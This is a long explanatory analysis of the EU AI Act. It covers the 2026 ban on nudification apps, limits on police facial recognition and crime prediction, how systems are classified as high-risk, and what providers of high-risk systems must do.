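The Commission had not planned a new ban when it proposed the 2026 amendment in November 2025. The Council added a ban on "nudification" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude, to its negotiating position in March 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Parliament put forward an equivalent ban at the same time. The two had a provisional deal by early May, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). In the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lawmakers cite the spread of these apps and describe the results as sexual violence, in particular against women. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*.

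The ban covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person engaged in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. It also covers child sexual abuse material, including wholly synthetic material, regardless of consent. An exception applies where national law recognises a defence, for example for police investigations or for testing whether a system complies with the ban.

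Existing law already covered part of what the new ban prohibits. The Commission's 2025 guidelines gave the generation of child abuse material as an example of exploiting children's vulnerability. But a case on that basis would have had to show that the AI distorted a child's behaviour, a requirement that fits poorly with the harm done by a fabricated picture. Under the new ban, authorities only have to examine what the system produces and why.

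A provider may not put a system on the market or into service if its intended purpose is to make the prohibited material. The same applies if the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result that users can get without significant technical modification, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such material. Someone who produces a prohibited image by accident does not break the ban, and neither does a design studio that uses a poorly protected image generator for furniture catalogues, even if the generator's provider does.

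The exclusion for personal use may not cover a private individual who makes fake nudes of a neighbour. The Commission wrote in 2025 that criminal activity cannot count as purely personal, even when nobody profits from it. If national law makes creating the picture a crime, the individual may therefore count as a deployer.

Most general image models were not built to undress people, so their makers have to worry about the second situation. The recitals list suitable safeguards: removing material from the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, detecting abuse and acting on reports. Safeguards are "adequate" if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce the chance of it. Article 5 is stricter and requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" it. If a determined user gets past a good filter once in ten thousand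 attempts, the provider would probably comply under the recital but might not under a strict reading of the article. Article 5 is binding, although courts use recitals to interpret it.

Makers do not have to remove nudity altogether. Pictures of invented adults remain lawful, as do cartoons, images in which the intimate parts are covered, and edits that only change the background of an existing nude. An app may specialise in sexual images of real people if it has a reliable way to collect and prove their consent. The exemption for covered bodies leaves a gap, since making an image of a colleague in a bikini without asking her does not break this ban. For a general image generator, it is difficult to tell whether the person is real. This is fairly easy when the user uploads a photograph, but not when the user types a name or a description.

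Open releases are harder still. A company that runs its model behind a website can monitor misuse and tighten its filters, but a developer can't do this for copies people have already downloaded. For this reason, the recitals require only corrections that are reasonable given how the system was released. But the initial safeguards must still withstand foreseeable attempts to get around them that need no "significant technical modification", a phrase the amendment does not define. Retraining a model on pornography might count as significant, but deleting a filter from published code, which may take a single line, probably would not. Published models that rely on a removable filter are therefore at greater legal risk than those whose developers kept the harmful material out of the training data.

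EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from a network of European digital-rights groups, accepts that the harms are real but objects that lawmakers rushed the ban and used the wrong procedure, since Article 112 already provides for regular reviews of the list. A review would have allowed more time to settle what counts as an adequate safeguard, but it would also have left the apps on sale for longer. EDRi also objects that the amendment still lets European companies export systems they may not sell at home.

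### Who enforces the bans

The bans applied for six months before authorities could punish anyone for breaking them. National authorities have been able to enforce Article 5 since 2 August 2025, and the European Data Protection Supervisor enforces it for the EU's own institutions. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a commentary by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, describes this arrangement as highly fragmented. In cross-border cases, the Commission can decide whether a system is prohibited, so that a product is not, for example, lawful in Austria but banned in Italy.

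The 2026 amendment moved some of this work to the Commission. With some exceptions, its AI Office now supervises AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group, as well as AI embedded in the largest online platforms and search engines. The Commission will therefore usually supervise a big AI company's image generator, while a national authority supervises a small nudification app that runs on another company's model.

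## How far may police use facial recognition and crime prediction?

The AI Act lets police use live biometric identification, such as facial recognition, in public places only for a few serious purposes, and only in countries that have passed a law allowing it. Police can search recordings far more freely. They may not use AI to predict from a profile alone that someone will commit a crime, but most other crime prediction remains legal as a high-risk use. Police use of biometric surveillance was among the biggest obstacles to a deal on the Act, according to Biometric Update's *EU’s provisional AI Act deal limits remote biometrics use after marathon negotiation*.

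The Act's term for this kind of facial recognition is *remote biometric identification*. Cameras at a station, for example, capture every passing face, and software compares each one with a watchlist. The Act calls this "real-time" if the match comes without significant delay, and "post" if police run the software on recordings. The term doesn't cover unlocking a phone with one's face, because the phone only checks whether the face belongs to its owner.

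### The fight over a full ban

The 2021 proposal banned live identification by police, with exceptions for finding victims, preventing attacks and catching suspects. Two months later, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data-protection regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) asked for a ban without exceptions. They wanted it to cover companies as well as police, and recognition by voice or gait as well as by face. Digital-rights groups also campaigned for a full ban.

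The EDPB and EDPS's *Joint Opinion 5/2021* (2021) objects that a facial recognition system has to scan everyone in a station to find a few people, and that nobody has worked out how to inform all the others properly. It adds that identifying people afterwards can be just as harmful, since anyone who expects the police to go through footage of a protest may decide to stay at home. The same cameras are no less intrusive when a private security firm runs them. The regulators also expected there would almost always be enough wanted suspects to justify leaving the system on.

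National governments widened the exceptions in the Council's position of December 2022. Parliament deleted them all in June 2023. It also wanted to ban facial recognition on recorded footage, unless a judge had approved the search in advance and it concerned a serious crime that had already happened. Most of the table comes from the Council of the EU's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023), a note by the Presidency, the member state then chairing the Council.

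| Text | Victims | Threats | Suspects | Authorisation in an emergency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 proposal | Potential victims of crime, including missing children | Imminent threat to life or safety, or a terrorist attack | Listed offences carrying at least three years in prison | During or after use |
| Council, December 2022 | As the proposal | No longer has to be imminent; adds health and critical infrastructure | Adds other offences carrying at least five years | Without undue delay, during use |
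| Parliament, June 2023 | No exception | No exception | No exception | Not applicable |
| Act, 2024 | Victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; missing persons | Imminent threat to life or safety; present or foreseeable terrorist attack | A shorter list of offences, carrying at least four years | Within 24 hours |

The Presidency argued that police must be able to keep using AI in their "vital work", and warned that member states had very little room to compromise on the bans. It gave no figures or cases to show how much live identification helps. The governments still had a reasonable argument, because Parliament's ban would have forbidden even a judge-approved search of one station for one kidnapped child, which is hard to describe as mass surveillance. But the regulators were right that police cannot use cameras to look for that child without scanning everyone else in the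 station.

Austria had a different objection. In a statement recorded by the Council of the EU (2024), it questioned whether a law about markets should limit police work at all, because the need for AI and its risks differ so much between policing and business.

The first four trilogues, between June and October 2023, did not settle the police rules. Before the fifth, the Presidency proposed that governments accept some of Parliament's new bans in a narrower form, including those on face scraping and emotion inference, and treat the other uses Parliament wanted to ban as high-risk. Governments would also accept a light version of Parliament's demand that deployers assess how high-risk systems affect fundamental rights. In return, Parliament would accept the exceptions for live identification, with more safeguards. Negotiators reached roughly this deal at the final trilogue, held from 6 to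 8 December.

Amnesty International criticised the deal for failing to ban mass surveillance in public. But nobody proposed an amendment to restore the full ban when Parliament voted on the agreed text in March 2024, according to the Council of the EU's *Outcome of the European Parliament's first reading* (2024).

### Live identification, step by step

Suppose that kidnappers have taken a girl, and police want to look for her using the cameras at a railway station. Under Article 5, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, they must do the following:

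1. Check that national law allows it. The Act itself gives police no power to use live identification. Each country decides whether to permit it for all, some or none of the purposes in the Act, and must send its rules to the Commission within 30 days of adopting them.
2. Show that the search is strictly necessary for a permitted purpose. Looking for the victim of an abduction is one.
3. Assess the effects on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database. In an emergency the registration can wait, but the assessment cannot.
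4. Get permission from a judge, or from an independent authority whose decisions are binding. In an emergency police can start first, but they must ask within 24 hours. If the answer is no, they must stop at once and delete the data and the results.
5. Keep to strict limits on time, place and the people they are looking for. Police may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are targeting, and may not take a decision with harmful legal effects on the strength of a match alone.
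6. Notify the market surveillance authority and the data-protection authority of each use. Both send yearly reports to the Commission, which publishes combined figures.

The rule against relying on a match alone matters because even accurate software makes many mistakes in a crowd. If 100,000 people pass through the station and the software wrongly flags one in 10,000, police will get about ten false alerts while looking for one girl.

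Parliament's negotiators improved these safeguards in the last days of the talks. The Presidency's November draft would have given police 48 hours to ask for permission in an emergency and let them postpone the rights assessment. The 2026 amendment did not change the rule on live facial recognition, but it delayed Article 27, which sets out what the assessment must contain, until December 2027. Police should still have to do an assessment in the meantime, because Article 5 already makes it a condition of live use.

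Regulators predicted that police would always have enough suspects to keep the cameras running. That prediction is now harder to defend, because each authorisation needs a specific target and a limited time and place. But Article 5 does not limit how many authorisations a force may obtain one after another. The exception for terrorism is also looser than in the 2021 proposal, because a "foreseeable" attack is enough. A government that considers an attack foreseeable for months could ask for long or repeated periods of scanning, and a judge would have to decide whether that was still strictly necessary. This would be hard for outsiders to monitor, since police register their systems in a part of the database that the public cannot see.

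Unlike most of the others, this ban covers only use, so companies may still sell live identification systems in the EU. It also applies only to law enforcement. If a supermarket scans customers' faces on its own behalf to find known shoplifters, data-protection law determines whether this is legal, although the regulators had wanted the Act to forbid it.

### Searching recordings

The Act treats facial recognition on recordings as high-risk, and Article 26 adds rules for police. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, police need authorisation for a targeted search for someone suspected or convicted of a crime. They can request it up to 48 hours after starting the search, and an administrative authority may grant it if a court can review the decision. The rules don't limit these searches to a list of serious offences or set a minimum sentence, so police can use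 them to look for a suspected shoplifter.

The Act also makes a large exception for putting a name to an unknown face, which is probably the most obvious use of the technology. A detective with a picture of an unknown robber may compare it with a police database without authorisation, because this is the "initial identification" of a suspect based on facts linked to the crime. She needs authorisation only for later steps, such as having software search a week of recordings from across the city for the man once she has identified him.

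Article 26 forbids untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a criminal threat or a missing person. If someone throws a bottle at a demonstration, police may try to identify the thrower. They may not try to identify everyone who marched, because that search, though linked to a crime, would go beyond what is strictly necessary to investigate it. Police must also record each search in the case file and report on their use of the technology every year.

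The EDPB and EDPS had warned about this kind of footage, and the final text only partly addresses their concerns. People who go to a protest cannot know whether police will later search the recordings, and the legal distinction between live and recorded footage does not reduce that worry. For police, however, a recording is evidence of something that has already happened, and officers have always gone through such evidence by eye. There is therefore a good case for looser rules when police are looking for one robber, but only a weak one when they are looking at a crowd.

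None of these rules on recordings applies yet. They are among the high-risk duties that the EU postponed to December 2027 in the 2026 amendment. Systems that public authorities already use by then have until August 2030. Until those dates, the main limits come from national law and an EU directive on police use of personal data.

### Predicting crime

Parliament wanted a broad ban on crime prediction, covering predictions about groups as well as individuals, minor administrative offences as well as crimes, and systems that relied on people's location or past offences. In November 2023 the Presidency proposed a much narrower ban and commented that predictive policing would "in most cases" remain high-risk rather than be banned. The Council of the EU's *Analysis of the final compromise text with a view to agreement* (2024), the Presidency's summary of the deal for governments, calls the result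 "limited and targeted".

The final ban covers AI systems that assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime, and do so "based solely" on profiling that person or assessing their personality. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for instance to predict their behaviour. The ban does not apply to systems that support a human's assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity.

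A police force would break the ban if it fed a program the age, address, nationality and debts of every resident, and the program listed 200 people likely to commit a burglary within a year. Nobody on the list has done anything to suggest that they will. Having an officer review the list before police visit anyone would do little to make this legal, because the officer would have only the same profiles.

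The ban does not cover a program that helps detectives weigh evidence linking a man to a burglary, such as footage of his van outside the house that night and his later sale of some of the stolen jewellery. It also does not cover a program that predicts which streets will have the most burglaries next week, because that program assesses places, not people. Police may still stop residents of those streets more often, and Parliament's reference to location and groups could have covered some of these systems.

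Previous convictions make the question harder. If the force adds old burglary convictions to its list of residents, a supplier could argue that the prediction no longer rests "solely" on profiling. The exemption gives this argument little support, because an old conviction is a fact about a past burglary rather than the predicted one. The definition of profiling is also wide enough to include criminal records. But Annex III classes tools that predict reoffending "not solely" on the basis of profiling as high-risk, which makes them legal in principle. Lawmakers evidently expected some such tools to remain legal, and a court may have to decide how much besides profiling a system must take into account.

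The EDPB and EDPS had asked for a ban on all these individual predictions, including the risk that an offender will reoffend. They argued that having a computer classify people by their future behaviour, regardless of their free will, offends human dignity. That objection applies just as much to a prediction based on a profile and one extra fact. The final rule protects people when police have no evidence against them, but it gives much less protection to anyone with a record.

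### Emergencies, tests and borders

Governments also won several exceptions from the ordinary high-risk rules. In an emergency, police may start using a system that has not passed its conformity assessment, and they do not need a judge's approval. Parliament had asked for such approval to be required, but the Presidency said this was unacceptable to the Council. In return, governments let the Commission review how national authorities grant these exemptions.

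Developers may also test high-risk systems on real people before release, usually with their informed consent. Police tests can go ahead without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible. In that case neither the test nor its outcome may harm the people involved, and the developer must delete their data afterwards. The January 2024 note lists starting such tests without prior authorisation as a concession to police, but it also lists approval by a market surveillance authority as a safeguard. Article 60 of the Act partly explains this, because a test counts as approved if the authority does not reply within 30 days, unless national law rules that out.

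In exchange, governments accepted that the supervisor of police AI must be the data-protection authority or another body that meets the conditions of the EU's directive on police data. This should make it harder for an interior ministry to supervise its own officers.

The rules for migration are looser still. Annex III's high-risk list includes AI lie detectors, tools that assess whether a traveller poses a security or migration risk, and tools that help officials examine asylum claims. The EDPB and EDPS had wanted to ban the lie detectors because nobody has proved that they work. The ban on crime prediction offers little protection here, because it does not cover predictions that a visitor will overstay a visa, at least where overstaying is not a crime. The ban on live identification does not cover border checkpoints either, because a recital says they are not publicly accessible spaces.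 AI in the EU's large databases on visas, asylum seekers and border crossings must comply by the end of 2030.

Some of this leniency can be defended, because border officials already check everyone's identity and a traveller at passport control has less anonymity to lose than a passer-by in a street. But that does not justify the lenient treatment of lie detectors or risk scores, and an asylum seeker is in a worse position than almost anyone to challenge a mistaken result.

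### Hungary and the line between live and recorded

Hungary tested the new rules about six weeks after they took effect. On 17 March 2025, members of its governing majority introduced a bill to ban assemblies that might break the country's law against LGBTQ "propaganda", and to let police identify participants by facial recognition. The bill was obviously aimed at the Budapest Pride march. Parliament passed it within a day, and it was due to take effect on 15 April, according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Legislative bullying of protesters* (2025).

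Before the change, Hungarian police could use facial recognition for a minor offence only if it carried a custodial sentence. They can now use it for every minor offence, including jaywalking, according to *Hungary’s new biometric surveillance laws violate the AI Act* by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL). ECNL and two other civil-liberties groups asked the Commission to take legal action against Hungary, Biometric Update reported in *Hungary law permitting live facial recognition at outlawed Pride event challenged*.

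The Act does not allow Hungarian police to use live facial recognition to identify people for attending a banned march. Attending one is not terrorism, does not threaten anyone's life and does not carry four years in prison, so none of the exceptions applies. A Commission spokesperson told Euronews (2025) that legality under the Act would depend on whether the police used the software in real time or afterwards.

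EDRi's *The Commission must uphold the AI Act and fundamental freedoms in Hungary* argues that the identification is live because police can film people, identify them automatically and investigate them on the spot. The Act's definition partly supports this reading, since it counts identification after a short delay as live to stop police from avoiding the ban by waiting a little. But it does not say how long a short delay may last. The EDPB and EDPS had complained in 2021 that the phrase "significant delay" was unclear.

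If police instead film the march and identify people the next day, the Act barely restricts them for now. Article 26 might eventually forbid this, since a petty offence may not count as the "criminal offence" required for a search of recordings. But Article 26 does not apply before December 2027, and Hungary's system may have until 2030 to comply, because police orders on it date back to 2016, according to EDRi's *New biometric surveillance laws in Hungary*. Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators on the Act, told Euronews that using the technology at the march would also breach the EU's general data-protection law. Marchers might therefore have to rely on that law, which predates the AI Act.

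So the critics were right that the distinction between live and recorded footage would cause trouble, although the exceptions for missing children and terrorists had little to do with it. In June 2025, days before the march, AlgorithmWatch's *Biometric anti-queer hostility in Hungary* (2025) announced a petition for a complete EU ban on facial recognition in public spaces. Such a ban would end the argument about live and recorded footage, but it would also stop police from using the technology there to search for the kidnapped girl. It would also have to be enforced, and a year after the Article 5 bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum found that no authority had announced any action under them, against Hungary or anyone else.

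## What makes a system high-risk, and how many systems are caught?

Under Article 6 of the AI Act, a system is high-risk either because it is, or is part of, a product that needs an outside safety check, or because its intended purpose is on the Annex III list of sensitive uses. Most of the Act's duties apply to high-risk systems, so for many companies the classification matters more than anything else in the law. The provider classifies the system before it goes on sale, and inspectors can overrule that decision later.

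The Act required the Commission to explain the classification, with examples, by 2 February 2026. The Commission missed that deadline and published draft guidelines on 19 May, according to *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The guidelines will not be binding, but Jones Day, a law firm, expects market surveillance authorities to use them as a benchmark (*Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk*, 2026). The consultation ran until 23 July, and the Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a guide from the compliance company Secure Privacy. Some of the examples below could still change.

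### AI in regulated products

Annex I lists EU product-safety laws. An AI system is high-risk through this list if:

- it is itself a product covered by one of those laws, or its provider intends it as a safety component of such a product; and
- the product must undergo a conformity assessment by an outside body.

A lift needs such an assessment. A camera system that stops the doors from closing on someone is a safety component, so it is high-risk. Software that sends the nearest lift to save people time is not high-risk, as long as a fault would only make them wait longer.

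"Safety component" is one of the hardest terms in the Act to apply, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner found in *Self-Service or Not?* (2025), a study of staff at a large industrial company. One reason is that the EU's Machinery Regulation defines the term differently, so an engineer who knows that law can misclassify a system without noticing.

In the 2026 amendment, the European Union tried to narrow and clarify the term. A component now has a "safety function" only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. A recital lists purposes that do not count on their own, including convenience, automation, better performance and help for the user. An AI component also does not have a safety function merely because it is part of a regulated product.

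The change is smaller than the recital suggests, because lawmakers kept the part of the old definition that covers any component whose failure or malfunction endangers people or property. For example, a program that varies a lift's speed to save electricity has no safety function, but it is still a safety component if a fault could stop the lift hard enough to injure passengers.

A system can also be high-risk under the outside-assessment condition even if no outside assessment takes place. Some product laws let a manufacturer choose between assessment by an outside body and its own check against harmonised standards. Another recital of the amendment confirms that the manufacturer keeps this choice when the product contains a high-risk AI system.

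Annex I has two sections. The Act's high-risk duties apply directly to AI in the products covered by Section A, such as lifts, toys and medical devices. Almost none of the Act applies to AI in the products covered by Section B, which include cars, trains and aircraft. Instead, the EU has to add equivalent requirements to the laws on those products.

The 2026 amendment moved machinery from Section A to Section B. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, an analysis by a French body that works on occupational risks, a manufacturer will in principle no longer need one conformity assessment under the AI Act for a safety component and another under the Machinery Regulation for the whole machine. The Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation that give a consistent level of protection. These must apply by 2 August 2028, when the high-risk duties also begin for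 AI in other regulated products. A system that stops a robot arm from hitting workers therefore remains high-risk in name, but machinery law will set its maker's duties. Whether workers lose any protection depends on how closely the Commission's requirements follow those in the AI Act.

Makers of other products got a weaker form of this relief. By August 2027, the Commission must identify where a Section A law already protects people at least as well as a duty in the AI Act, and it can then limit that duty.

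### The eight areas of Annex III

Annex III covers eight areas and gives a closed list of specific uses in each, so a system is not high-risk just because it belongs to one of those areas. The table pairs one high-risk use in each area with a similar use that is not high-risk. Most of the examples come from the European Commission's draft, and those on hackers and published judgments follow the Act's recitals.

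| Area | High-risk | Not high-risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biometrics | Recognising people in a crowd by the way they walk | Checking that a traveller's face matches the photograph in their passport |
| Critical infrastructure | A safety component in a city's water supply | A component that only protects the waterworks against hackers |
| Education and training | Deciding who gets a university place | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for |
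| Employment | Ranking job applicants | Helping a jobseeker to tailor a CV to a vacancy |
| Essential services and benefits | Scoring a person's creditworthiness | Scoring a company on its balance sheet |
| Law enforcement | Judging for the police how reliable a piece of evidence is | An accounting firm's search for money laundering, to meet its own legal duties |
| Migration, asylum and borders | Helping officials to assess visa applications | Scanning visa files into fixed folders and marking exact duplicates |
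| Justice and democracy | Helping a judge to research and apply the law | Removing names from published judgments |

The tools that sort school applications or file visa documents would be subject to the high-risk duties if not for a conditional exemption for minor tasks.

A system's classification does not change if a human makes the final decision. A tool that ranks job applicants is still high-risk when a recruiter decides on every applicant, because its purpose is the same. Otherwise any provider could avoid the duties by adding a human approval step. Providers also cannot avoid them by splitting a system into parts that look harmless, because the Commission treats parts that together influence a decision about someone as one system. It applies this to AI agents that pass work to each other.

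The high-risk employment area includes access to self-employment. In its draft guidelines, the Commission gives the example of an online platform that ranks self-employed people for consumers who need a job done. On this reading, a website that recommends plumbers is high-risk because its ranking can decide who gets work. Such platforms do affect tradespeople in this way, but few of their owners will think of themselves as recruiters. If the example stays in the final guidelines, the high-risk rules could cover a large number of ordinary marketplaces.

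Whether an app for managing workers is high-risk also depends on what it does. An app that withholds delivery slots from couriers who often decline jobs is high-risk because it allocates work according to their behaviour, but one that uses only neutral facts, such as who is available and close enough, is not. Permanently blocking a courier's account can count as ending a work relationship, even if the courier is nominally self-employed. According to the Commission, the high-risk list does not cover software for everyday management, such as scheduling lunch breaks within a shift.

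The draft defines high-risk credit scoring narrowly. A system that a bank uses to assess a company owner who personally backs a loan to the company is not high-risk, because the company is the main beneficiary, even though the owner could lose a house over the loan.

### The exemption for minor tasks

The 2021 proposal had no exemption, so every system with a listed use was high-risk. The Council's position of December 2022 exempted systems whose output was "purely accessory" to the decision and therefore unlikely to create a significant risk. Parliament's position of June 2023 made a listed system high-risk only if it posed a "significant risk" of harm. A provider that thought its system posed no such risk would have had to notify an authority, which could object within three months.

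In September 2023 more than a hundred civil-society organisations asked the negotiators to restore the 2021 rule. They objected that providers would decide whether the law's main duties applied to them, and would have a strong incentive to say they did not. Parliament's legal service also criticised the exemption that autumn, finding that leaving this decision to developers created legal uncertainty and fitted poorly with the Act's aims.

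Supporters of an exemption replied that without one the law would cover trivial tools, and the Commission's draft supports them. It exempts programs that schedule job interviews, email applicants to confirm that their application has arrived, or check whether a lawyer is on the bar's register. Requiring a risk management file for the confirmation emails would protect nobody. But this only justifies having an exemption, and the critics' better objection was about who gets to apply it. Under Parliament's version, each claim would at least have gone to an authority before anyone relied on it.

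The final Act kept the exemption, replaced the general tests with four specific conditions, and left the decision with the provider. A system with a listed use escapes the high-risk duties if it meets any one of these conditions in Article 6(3):

- *It performs a narrow procedural task.* It may sort documents into fixed categories or find duplicates. It may not label them "useful" and "less useful", because that is already a judgment about the case.
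- *It improves the result of a finished human activity.* It may polish a text that an official has written, or flag contradictions in it. It may not produce a substantially different answer.
- *It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them.* It may point out that a teacher has marked one class more harshly than usual. It may not replace or influence the marks unless a person properly reviews them.
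- *It prepares for an assessment.* It may find the legal provisions that an official needs for a benefits claim. It may not recommend whether to grant the claim.

Under the draft, a provider whose system meets one of the conditions does not also have to prove that the system is low-risk. But the Commission wants authorities to interpret the conditions narrowly and to check that the system does not materially influence the outcome of a decision.

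A single feature can determine whether a system is high-risk. An AI system that writes a job description is exempt if a recruiter chooses the tasks and qualifications, but high-risk if it chooses the qualifications itself, because they help determine who has a chance of getting the job.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk if its use is on the list, even if it meets one of the four conditions. As in the ban on crime prediction, profiling means evaluating people automatically from their personal data, so simply grouping them by age or height does not necessarily count. This rule answers much of the critics' objection, because the systems they feared most score or rank people, which usually involves profiling. The provider still makes the initial decision about whether its system profiles people.

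The profiling rule also has a drawback for employers trying to find bias in their hiring. A program that searches anonymised hiring records for signs of bias is exempt, but one that also evaluates individual recruiters is profiling them and loses the exemption. An employer can therefore use an exempt tool to check whether its hiring is biased, but software that profiles its interviewers to find the biased one is high-risk.

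A provider that relies on the exemption must write down its assessment before the system goes on the market. Under the draft, the assessment should state:

1. what the system is for;
2. which listed use it falls under;
3. which condition it meets, and why; and
4. why it does not profile anyone.

The provider must also enter the system in an EU database. Market surveillance authorities can ask for the assessment, reclassify the system and order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules. They can fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid those rules.

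The 2026 amendment kept this registration, which lawmakers called crucial for market surveillance and public accountability, but shortened the form. Providers no longer have to summarize the grounds for the exemption or list the countries where they sell the system. An outsider can look up which condition a provider relies on, but not why the provider thinks it applies. A rejected applicant who wanted to know why would probably have to persuade an authority to request the assessment. Registration adds little work because the provider has to write the full assessment anyway, so deleting the summary saves companies very little effort and removes the part that would have been most useful to critics.

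### Three tools for hiring

Suppose that an employer buys a tool that ranks applicants, another that reformats their CVs, and a subscription to a general chatbot.

The ranking tool compares each CV with the job description and gives the recruiter a list of the five best candidates. Annex III covers systems that filter applications and evaluate candidates. The tool meets none of the four conditions for an exemption, because ranking is neither a procedural nor a merely preparatory task. It also profiles applicants, which would rule out an exemption anyway. The European Commission treats a nearly identical product as high-risk, even if recruiters are free to ignore the list.

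The second tool converts CVs into one format and puts applicants' degrees and previous jobs into a database that recruiters can search. Its use is also on the list, but it is exempt as long as it does not evaluate anyone. The draft describes such a system as performing a narrow procedural task but mistakenly cites the condition for preparatory tasks, which does not change the result.

The reformatting tool is close to the boundary, however. The Commission regards a program as high-risk if recruiters enter criteria, such as years of experience, and it returns a shortlist of matching people. A recruiter could get the same names by searching the database of reformatted CVs with the same criteria. The distinction seems to be whether the AI only organises the information or also does the matching. That will be hard to apply to modern search tools, which rank results by how well they match. The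 reformatting tool would also lose its exemption if its provider built it into the ranking tool, since the Commission would then assess the two together.

Under paragraph 12 of the draft, the European Commission would treat a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for a wide range of tasks and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, particularly where those uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. A chatbot that writes poems and summarises reports can also rank CVs, for example, so it could be high-risk even if its provider has never mentioned recruitment. The exclusion has to be clear and specific, and the provider's other materials must not contradict it. Ruling out recruitment in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising shows a personnel manager using the chatbot.

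Paragraph 12 goes beyond the obvious reading of the Act, which leaves it to the provider to specify the intended purpose. A provider that never mentions hiring has not specified it. The Act also has a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for uses outside the intended purpose, so a use should not count as intended just because it is foreseeable. The Commission does have a practical reason for its reading, because otherwise a provider could sell its chatbot to personnel departments across Europe and avoid the high-risk duties by leaving hiring out of the manual. A provider that advertises a system as able to do anything has also arguably specified a wide range of purposes. The part about misleading advertising therefore seems sound, but a court might well reject the part about silence.

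Most chatbot providers could avoid the problem by ruling out the listed uses in their terms and keeping their marketing consistent, which would shift responsibility to their customers. Under Article 25, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider. An employer that broke the chatbot's terms by using it to rank applicants could therefore become responsible for a high-risk system that it did not build and cannot inspect. A large employer might buy a proper ranking tool instead, but a small one may never find out that pasting CVs into a chatbot has legal consequences.

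### How many systems are high-risk?

In 2021 the Commission estimated that 5 to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. It needed the figure to estimate the law's cost, and did not classify a sample of real systems to get it.

appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in business, did classify real systems. In 2023 it went through 106 that companies use in departments such as personnel, production and marketing. It judged 18% of them to be high-risk and 42% low-risk, and could not tell for the remaining 40%. The true share in its sample could therefore have been anything from 18%, if none of the unclear systems was high-risk, to 58%, if all of them were.

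The two estimates cover different sets of systems. The Commission's includes all AI applications, many of which, such as spam filters and video games, are clearly not on the high-risk list. appliedAI looked only at companies' uses of AI, some of which, such as hiring and managing staff, are on the list. It also chose its systems to cover a range of business functions rather than to represent the market, so 18% is not an estimate for European AI as a whole. appliedAI's results are better evidence that the classification was hard to apply, because people who had studied the law could not classify two in five of the systems.

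Both figures also predate the final law. Since then, the exemption for minor tasks has taken some systems out of the high-risk category, and the 2026 definition of a safety component should take out a few more. The Commission's guidelines on the definition of AI may remove many traditional credit scores, but its draft guidelines on high-risk systems would add other systems because of how they treat marketplaces and general chatbots. Nobody seems to have repeated the count under the current rules, so the old percentages should not be quoted as current.

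The final text of 2024 did not make classification easy either. Schnitzer and colleagues, who all work at Siemens, built an online tool that takes users through the Act's tests one question at a time. They tried it with 78 employees of an unnamed company with more than 100,000 staff. Eleven each classified one of their own AI projects while researchers watched, including software that detects fights on trains and a program that controls heating in buildings. The other 67 then used the tool alone, while it recorded how often they opened the explanations and examples.

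Of those 67, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine mentioned the question on whether a product law in Annex I covers the system and requires an outside assessment. Annex I listed 20 such laws, each with its own scope and procedures, and the researchers concluded that most practitioners could not reasonably be expected to know them in enough detail. In the group that researchers had watched, only half of those who answered a later questionnaire felt confident classifying a system with the tool alone. Some had also misread the questions about banned uses and considered how someone might misuse their system instead of what it was for.

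The study measured how people coped, but not whether their answers were correct, and it does not report the share of systems that turned out to be high-risk. Participants worked before the Commission's guidelines came out, but they had definitions, worked examples and an expert's contact details, which is more help than a small firm is likely to have. The 2026 amendment should make the question about product law easier for machinery makers, but the list stays much the same for everyone else.

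The EU database should provide better numbers once the rules for Annex III apply in December 2027. Providers will then have to register most systems with a listed use, including those they consider exempt, so researchers will be able to count how many providers accept the high-risk label and how many claim the exemption. The count will still leave out AI that is high-risk only because it is part of a regulated product, since the Act does not require providers to register it. It will also leave out any system whose provider wrongly believes that its use is not on the list.

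## What must makers and users of high-risk systems do?

The duties for high-risk systems are in Articles 8 to 27, which AGORA reproduces in their 2024 wording. Most of them fall on the provider, which usually certifies its own compliance. An employer, bank or public office that uses the system has fewer duties. A tool that ranks job applicants is high-risk because recruitment is listed in Annex III, so its provider must comply from 2 December 2027.

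Under Article 8, the provider must meet the requirements in a way that fits the tool's intended purpose and the current state of the art. Providers of a CV ranker and a surgical robot may therefore have to do quite different things to meet the same requirement.

### What the provider must build and write down

Article 9 requires the provider to run a documented risk-management process throughout the tool's life to find known and foreseeable risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider must also consider foreseeable misuse, such as an employer using the tool on its own staff to decide whom to dismiss. If the provider finds that the tool marks people down for career gaps, which would hurt women who took time off to raise children, it must first try to remove the problem through design, then limit any remaining risk and tell employers about it. Before selling the tool,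 the provider must test it against measures and thresholds that it set in advance.

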